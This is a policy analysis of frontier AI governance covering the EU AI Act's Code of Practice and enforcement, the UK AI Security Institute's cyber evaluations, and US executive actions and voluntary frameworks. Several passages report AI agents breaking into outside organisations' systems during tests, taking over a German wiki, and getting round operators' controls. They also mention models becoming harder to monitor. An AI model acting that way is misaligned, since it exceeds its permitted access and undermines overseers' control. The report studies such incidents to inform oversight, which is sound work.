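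The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is a natural place to work on making companies' risk tiers comparable. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, reports that the Office set it up on 2 February 2026 to help the Code's 29 signatories apply it consistently. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments and complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could also show whether a company's forecasts had been right. The Taskforce can encourage signatories to draw comparable tiers but can't compel them, because the Code lets each company define its own.

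The AI Office has less trouble standardising management. Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines how companies should interpret this commitment. Companies must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For a cyber risk, the head of the product might own the risk, a separate risk team might support and monitor the work, auditors might provide assurance, and a board committee might oversee all three. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a culture in which they take a balanced view of risk.

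The report interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. The report doesn't change the Code, but its checklist could help the AI Office as much as the companies. An official can tell from documents whether a company has named someone to own a risk, but needs far more expertise to judge whether the company has put its second tier in the right place.

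According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can issue guidance between reviews. It will invite signatories to sign any new version, and they can withdraw their signatures at any time. The Office can therefore revise the Code much faster than a standards body can write a standard, but it needs the companies' consent each time.

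### The powers in force since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only work with providers on their compliance. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and using each one prepares the Office to use the next.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn the provider that it risks a fine for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures, up to recalling a model. Article 101 allows fines when a provider, intentionally or negligently, breaks the relevant rules, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a corrective measure or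 refuses access to a model.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For example, the Commission could fine a provider with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers.

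The larger provider takes in €600 million about every 11 days. It might accept the maximum fine if releasing a model ahead of a rival were worth more. So for the biggest companies, losing the right to sell a model in the EU is probably a more serious threat than a fine.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious cases came in July 2026, just before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

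Formal information requests followed in late August. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them, while Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August. Most concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

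In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, had confirmed that the Commission was looking into Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office had sent its questions on the advice of the Scientific Panel, independent experts who support enforcement. Punto Informatico calls this an investigation, but Mondaq describes such requests as a tool used before formal proceedings.

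The Commission then asked a second round of questions, a step well short of an evaluation, a recall or a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

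These cases may also depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

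Some lawyers dispute the Commission's view that the Act covers internal models, and a court may eventually have to decide. The lawyers have a good argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 55 mentions risks from development, which supports the Commission's view, but that phrase may well refer only to the development of models that a provider later sells. If so, an internal model would stay outside the law however much damage it did.

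The incident rules have a related gap. As TNW notes, it isn't clear that any reporting deadline starts without harm. OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, but nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from that incident.

### Companies that have not signed

Meta and Chinese developers were still missing from the list of signatories in February 2026. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet had both called the Code unworkable before it came out, although Alphabet's Google later signed.

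Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it must still show that it meets its duties under Article 55, and the Commission assesses whether it has. Meta's own safety framework would be natural evidence, and it would not need to follow the Code's structure, including its forecasts and measurable tiers. The AI Office would then have to judge Meta against the general wording of the law, which would take more work and make Meta harder to compare with other companies. Meta also gives up the Commission's promise to focus on whether a signatory keeps to the Code.

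Companies' freedom to leave the Code may be a bigger weakness than Meta's absence from it. Suppose the AI Office revised the Code so that every signatory had to use the same cyber tiers. A company that expected its next model to fall in a high tier could decline to sign the new version and rely on its own methods. The AI Office can use the Code to spread practices that most companies already accept, but the Commission would need a harmonised standard or common specifications to impose a threshold that some reject.

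### Relying on the companies' own judgement

Martino Lena argues that providers present many of their value judgements as technical necessities. When OpenAI tested Astra, for example, it had to decide how to score the model's refusals of dangerous tasks. It counted them as successes, assuming that the model had the ability and only its training held it back. This can overstate what a model can do, while counting refusals as failures could miss a real danger. If a model completed 40 tasks out of 100, refused 30 and failed 30, OpenAI's method would score it 70% and the opposite method 40%.

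OpenAI partly disclosed its choice, but the Code does not require companies to identify such decisions as judgements. Martino Lena proposes that the next version include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points where these judgements arise. Providers would state what they decided at each point and why. She does not want the Office to prescribe the decisions, because she considers fixed safety standards too ambitious for a technology that changes this fast. Her caution seems right for questions such as how much risk is acceptable, but excessive for how to count refusals. The AI Office could ask every company to report both scores, with almost no extra effort.

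Disclosure is of limited use if nobody checks it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the AI safety campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to be able to verify details such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. They also ask the Commission to follow up its information requests, if necessary by running its own evaluations, removing models from the market and imposing fines.

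The AI Office can test models itself under Article 92. It also receives unredacted frameworks, which competitors never see, from every company that has signed the safety chapter. If five of these companies treated a certain score as second tier and a sixth treated it as first tier, the Office could ask the sixth to explain. But it could not overrule that company merely because its threshold was unusual.

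### Staff and access to models

Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The report came after news about Anthropic's Mythos model had led to questions about whether the EU could enforce its own rules. These staff have to read every signatory's frameworks and reports, judge the alternatives that other companies offer, and follow up on incidents. Full evaluations would add to their work.

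The AI Office can draw on outside help. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Scientific Panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission's work. The Panel's advice on the autumn requests has already influenced enforcement. But an advisory group cannot easily replace permanent staff who build and run tests, and the AI Office has less experience running its own evaluations than doing any other part of its job.

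Access to models used to be an obstacle as well. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, published by The Decoder, described the EU's dependence on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic also offered ENISA access to Mythos, but turned down a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson told reporters the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office had its powers.

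The Commission now has that right for models on the EU market. It is uncertain how well the AI Office could use it, because a model's dangerous abilities may appear only when skilled testers draw them out. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would give officials practical experience as well as access. Getting information from insiders takes far fewer resources. The Commission has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models and suspect the provider of breaking the rules.

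### Political pressure and the limits of the EU market

Some of the early resistance came from European companies. In July 2025 more than 45 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. The Commission refused. A year later the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties of frontier developers in place.

Enforcement will probably be harder against developers based in the United States, where most of the leading ones are. A large fine on one of them could start a dispute with the American government, so the Commission may hesitate to use its strongest powers. However, it has fined American technology companies under other EU digital laws. The newsletter that reported on the Taskforce lists fines of €200 million for Meta in April 2025 and €120 million for X that December. Those cases make a fine under the AI Act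 more plausible, although neither concerned a technology that governments consider as strategically important as AI.

A developer also generally has no duties under Article 55 of the Act for a model it keeps off the EU market. This geographical limit matters less for finished products, because few developers will want to give up European customers, and the evaluations a company does for the EU cover the same model it sells elsewhere.

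Models that never become products are the greater concern, since a company could use its most capable system for its own research and sell only weaker ones. Virkkunen has raised such incidents with the G7, the G20 and the UN, arguing that they often cross borders. Within the EU, the Code provides some protection because signatories have promised to judge whether the risk is acceptable before they continue developing a model and before they release it. Meta has made no such promise under the Code, and any signatory can withdraw its promise.

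## What the UK AI Security Institute and its international network can supply

The AI Office has a legal right to test models but little experience of doing so. The UK AI Security Institute has more experience, having tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, but it cannot oblige a developer to do anything. It can still influence a shared standard by working out how to measure a danger, applying the same measurement to several companies' models and publishing the results.

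### Mandate, money and legal status

The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test leading models before and after release, inform British ministers and allied governments about new AI abilities, and study ways to reduce the risks. It has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 40 people working on AI safety at the AI Office, who must also enforce a law. The Institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

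The institute's funding was £66 million in 2025/26, which its website gives as the annual figure. In October 2025 the science ministry planned £60 million for each of the following four years, which it considered enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). This is a 9% cut before inflation, while the models need longer and harder tests. The ministry called its figures a guide, so the amount could change.

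In 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the institute as a directorate of DSIT, so it is part of a ministry rather than an independent authority, and it has no statutory powers. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. Britain has no legal power to obtain access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment.

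A bill before Parliament may fill part of the gap on incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that it could find out how AI security incidents happen. Ministers would add the details later in secondary legislation.

Commentators disagree about the scope of the new clause. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Both are opinion pieces, and the secondary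 legislation could match either account. Both describe powers for the government, so ministers would still have to decide the institute's role.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The institute's tests of AI models' hacking ability show how a body without powers can prepare a standard. It has to negotiate access to models, build a test, run it on models from several companies and report the results.

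Under voluntary agreements, the main developers let the institute examine models before release. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026.

The institute had to keep building harder tests as models improved. It began by questioning models in a chat window and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a single skill, while someone attacking a real company has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

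The UK AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, explores it, and then takes complete control. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

In each run, testers direct the model to attack and give it up to 100 million tokens. They record how many of the 32 steps it completes. Counting steps made the test informative even before any model could finish it.

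Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems.

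The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no security staff responding to attacks and little defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. The institute doesn't claim to know whether the model could defeat a well-defended one.

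### What a common test settles

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 attacked the same practice network the same number of times, so a gap between their scores can't come from two companies using different networks.

However, ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The gap between the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could also be luck. If the two models were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. A standard that attached duties to full completions would need more runs. It could also use the average number of steps, which includes information from failed attempts.

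A standard would also have to identify the exact version of a model. A newer version of Mythos Preview kept the same name but had six successes, up from three. The difference could be due to chance, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower supports the institute's view that it was stronger.

The drafters would also have to decide how many tokens to allow, and the right number depends on what the test is for. For a separate set of narrower tasks, the institute caps models at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new ones. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can manage. A low cap is useful for tracking progress, but it hides some of what a model can do. Someone deciding whether a release is safe needs to know the most an attacker could get out of the model, and on the network attack, models were still improving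 at 100 million tokens.

None of these choices determines what score is acceptable. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts. An attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, as in the simulation. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the security team and end the attack. Two experts could therefore look at the same test results, and one could reasonably judge the 30% success rate intolerable while the other judged it manageable.

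A high score would also not show which level of a company's framework a model had reached. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on well-protected systems, so a model could take over this undefended network in ten out of ten attempts without meeting the definition. The institute is developing simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, which would give better evidence about OpenAI's threshold.

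Any test of this kind will also become outdated quickly. In April the institute reported the first completed attack, and in May it reported a model that usually succeeded. It estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can handle doubles within months. A standard should therefore require the current version of a test that the institute maintains, rather than describe one simulated network in its text.

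### The limits of consent

The institute appears to have temporarily lost some of its access in autumn 2026. In a letter published in September, it said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states outright that the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the US. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

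On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If the reports are right, the institute needs the American government's consent as well as the developers'. Longer contracts would not solve this, because a company is unlikely to defy its own government to keep a British contract. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer under pressure from Washington might then delay its release there. The EU's right of access could face the same pressure, though the Commission can offer more in return because its market is much larger.

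Developers have good reason to fix many of the flaws that the institute finds, especially those that customers or criminals would soon discover. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, however, was concerned about cases where the institute considers a model dangerous but the company considers it safe. The institute can then warn ministers or publish its findings, but the company can still go ahead.

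Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the MPs' plan for a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The separation seems sensible, because developers would probably show less to testers who could also punish them. Some might still become more guarded if the regulator regularly acted on the institute's findings.

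Besides cyber-attacks, the institute studies attempts by AI systems to evade control, AI's influence on people's opinions, and society's resilience. But its published list of research areas doesn't include damage to fundamental rights, which signatories of the EU's Code must assess. A standard that drew all its tests from the institute would probably cover hacking well but discrimination poorly.

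The institute's work also depends on what the government of the day wants, because ministers can change its budget or priorities without a new law, just as they changed its name. At the end of 2026, the institute has the government's attention. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham has announced a Cabinet committee on AI and wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

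So far, new duties for developers have lagged behind this interest. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the October announcements contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The government's amendment on AI incidents, tabled a week after Narayan's speech, answers part of Polo's criticism.

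### The international network

A test from one government's institute would carry more weight if other governments used it too. The international network of institutes is the natural place to arrange this. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and Britain took over as coordinator. The narrower purpose may help keep the group together, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. It also makes governments less likely to use the network to settle how much risk is acceptable.

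The network's members have tested models together as well as discussed methods. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford, mentions pre-release evaluations that the UK institute carried out with partners in the US, Japan and Singapore. The UK institute and the US centre examined OpenAI's o1 model this way. The brief also links to a pilot joint testing exercise that the network published in November 2024.

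Joint testing is useful only if a difference between two laboratories' scores can be explained. The UK institute's results for GPT-5.5 show how easily such differences could arise. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of the institute's six longest narrow tasks every time. When testers removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time as well. A laboratory that used the cap and one that didn't would therefore get different scores for the same model on that task, although neither had made a mistake.

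The network's first best-practice document, which members completed around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to choose a benchmark that fits an evaluation's purpose, how to keep the model's settings and scoring comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability, and what to log. It is written for independent evaluators and complements guidance from NIST, so a standards body could reuse much of it.

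The members had already published eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026). Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading the model's transcripts. They should give the uncertainty in each score, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to policymakers. They should match the test conditions to the purpose of the test, which may be to find the best a model can do or to imitate ordinary use. They should also test in different languages and cultural settings, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another. A network that includes Kenya, Japan and France is much better placed to do this than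 the UK institute alone.

These are sound practices that few experts would object to. The questions the members left open are closer to what a standard for dangerous abilities would have to decide. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, which explains how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Without one, a standard could make scores comparable but leave readers unsure how any score relates to danger. They also had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, although a common template is one of the easier things for a standards body to write.

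The institutes also asked how much evaluators should publish. A developer that knew every detail of the simulated network attack could train its model to pass the test, and a criminal could learn from those details. But outsiders can't repeat a test whose contents are secret. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators state their aims and methods openly and withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or working jailbreaks. A formal standard could likewise publish the number of runs, the token limit and the scoring, while the institutes kept the simulated network secret.

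### Three groups that could write standards

In 2024, Fort rated her three possible groups of standard-setting countries on how quickly they could respond to changes in the technology, how widely others would accept their work, and how much technical expertise they would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
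| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The worldwide membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpreting how models work |

The Seoul signatories were ten rich countries and the EU. Fort expected such a small and fairly like-minded group to agree quickly and revise its standards often. It could later submit them to ISO and IEC, which could turn them into international standards. Other countries, especially China, might reject rules they had no part in writing, but she thought the institutes' reputation could lead some to copy the rules anyway. Most of the institutes would have needed a wider mandate and more staff.

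Talks between the US and China would involve the two countries with the strongest AI industries, but they would probably be private and exclude companies, campaigners and poorer countries. Fort recommended starting with procedures, such as what each side does after an incident, because these could build trust. She saw American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the main obstacle.

The institutes would have the smallest role in the worldwide group. Each country has one member organisation in ISO, usually its national standards body, so an institute could only advise that body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group. This could still be valuable, since national standards bodies often lack deep knowledge of AI and may otherwise depend on companies for it.

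Several of Fort's assumptions no longer hold. The reported American request to keep models from British testers weakens the case for treating the Seoul signatories as like-minded, at least on access. The UK institute is still a research organisation, without the standard-setting mandate that she considered necessary. The network has also moved away from her own example, safety thresholds, towards methods of measurement. But it now includes Kenya, which did not sign the Seoul Declaration, so poorer countries may find its work a little easier to accept. China had no official counterpart to the institutes when she wrote, but Thurnherr and colleagues include it among the countries that had set one up by early 2025. That removes one practical difficulty for talks between China and the US, although the two countries still mistrust each other.

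Her ratings still support dividing the work between a small group of institutes, which can write and revise test methods quickly, and ISO and IEC, which can give the more stable parts wider acceptance.

### Working with the AI Office

The Oxford brief covers how closely the UK institute and the AI Office should work together on each task, and distinguishes four levels of engagement. Collaboration means that staff from both solve a problem together. Coordination means that each adapts its own work to fit with the other's and avoid duplication. Communication means that they share information without expecting each other to change course. Separation means that they deliberately work apart, for example because the information is too sensitive to share.

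For a new cyber test, the two bodies might design a defended network together and coordinate on who tests which model, so that each could use the other's scores. If a tested model later took part in a real attack, they would tell each other. Each would keep confidential company information to itself.

They would also choose their own limits for acceptable risk. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend joint research on how to measure and set thresholds, but suggest that each side adapt the thresholds to its own priorities and tolerance of risk. Britain and the EU could then both accept a report that a model had captured a network in 3 of 10 attempts, but only one of them might object to the model's release.

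When the brief was published in March 2025, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none. The Office had not yet found a lead scientific adviser, and its Code was still a draft. The brief therefore proposed that the UK lead on new test methods while the EU concentrated on standardising evaluations and building them into regulation.

The gap in experience remains, although the Office now has its adviser and a finished Code. Access to models has changed more. The Commission's right to evaluate models is in force, and in September the British side saw how insecure voluntary access could be. These changes strengthen the case for the UK institute to design a test and the AI Office to run it. The Office could use a simulated network like "The Last Ones" in an Article 92 evaluation even if a developer had refused to give the British access to the model.

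The Office would need trained people as well as the software. The brief proposes that the two bodies jointly fund researchers who rotate between their offices, which would help. British law may allow closer cooperation with the EU than with some of the network's other members. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore belong to none of these, so the UK institute might be able to share its test methods with them but not what the government had learned from an incident.

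## The US government's AI testing centre and its voluntary agreements

Most leading frontier developers are American, so the US centre can ask for their models without another government's consent, which the UK institute apparently needs. The centre is also part of NIST, an agency that has long written technical guidance that companies follow by choice. But it has no legal power over developers, and in June 2026 President Trump gave an intelligence agency the job of deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities.

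### What the centre does

The centre "facilitates testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026). It can test models before release only if developers agree. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also chose to publish reports on what models could do and how they compared, until officials stopped it in June.

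NIST also uses the centre's work in its guidance. Its second public draft of guidelines on AI misuse includes a glossary, advice on measurement, and separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Most company frameworks already cover these dangers, so the draft could provide definitions for a shared standard. Other documents are more preliminary, such as a report on monitoring AI systems after release (NIST, 2026), which draws on three workshops that the centre held in 2025 and a literature review. The report sorts current practices into categories and lists open questions and repeated calls for more guidance.

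NIST's consortium lets outside experts comment on this work. One of its task groups deals with the abilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data withheld from developers.

### How the mandate narrowed

In 2024 the centre was well placed to write a shared standard. Leading companies had agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the Biden administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

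Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyber-attacks. The shift is incomplete, because in October 2026 the centre helped publish guidance on AI agents that get round their operators' controls.

The changes of June 2026 did more to limit what the centre could adopt. A new executive order gave it no power to make decisions on frontier models, and officials told it to stop publishing evaluations. A national-security memo from the same week named security officials but not the centre in its section on AI threats. The centre could still test models and write guidance, but it could no longer set a federal threshold or publish a model's scores.

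### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. NIST had only an advisory role, through the Commerce Secretary.

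A company training a model that may be unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass the classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to strengthen their defences.

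The length of the review was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to find every risk.

The order binds federal agencies but not developers, and it rules out using section 3 to create compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless stresses the extent of the government apparatus it sets up. Developers may also feel more pressure to accept a voluntary review than the text suggests, since declining one doesn't guarantee that the government won't restrict their models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced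 cyber abilities.

The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

Nobody outside the government checks the NSA's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

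The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. This would suit NIST, which could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified test.

### The unpublished testing framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed it at the White House the next day, and those present agreed to it. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the administration had still not released the text.

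Outsiders know about the framework only from reporters' sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. One of her sources said that neither "state of the art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Developers submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several parts of the government review it. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published by CNA in October, mentions that the centre has a role in the framework.

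During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's employees may have only limited access to it. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which EU law may not cover. But the restriction is voluntary, and outsiders cannot check whether a developer complied.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This is a serious gap because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, though Chinese companies might have refused a voluntary American review anyway. Smaller American developers disagree about how the exemption would affect them. It could help them catch up with the leaders, but customers might prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

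The government has a good reason to keep the test tasks secret. Secrecy about the framework's definitions and procedures is harder to justify, and it prevents the framework from becoming a shared standard. Without access to those definitions and procedures, a developer that missed the White House meeting cannot align its thresholds with the federal one, the AI Office cannot compare the framework with the Code of Practice, and a standards committee cannot improve the framework.

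### The White House accord

Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed it, but Microsoft did not. Trump posted the document on his social network as the "White House Accord", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports.

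The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four "layers" of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
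- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

The accord sets a standard for management processes. None of its four layers includes a capability threshold or a rule for holding back a model. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring software had stopped working for a week while a new model was in training, the auditor would report this to the board committee, which would make sure the company repaired the software. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government, the public or the other signatories.

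Each company also chooses its own auditor. Unlike California's SB 813, the four layers don't assign anyone to decide which auditors are qualified. NIST could publish criteria for auditors without any new power over developers, and the companies could then promise to use those criteria.

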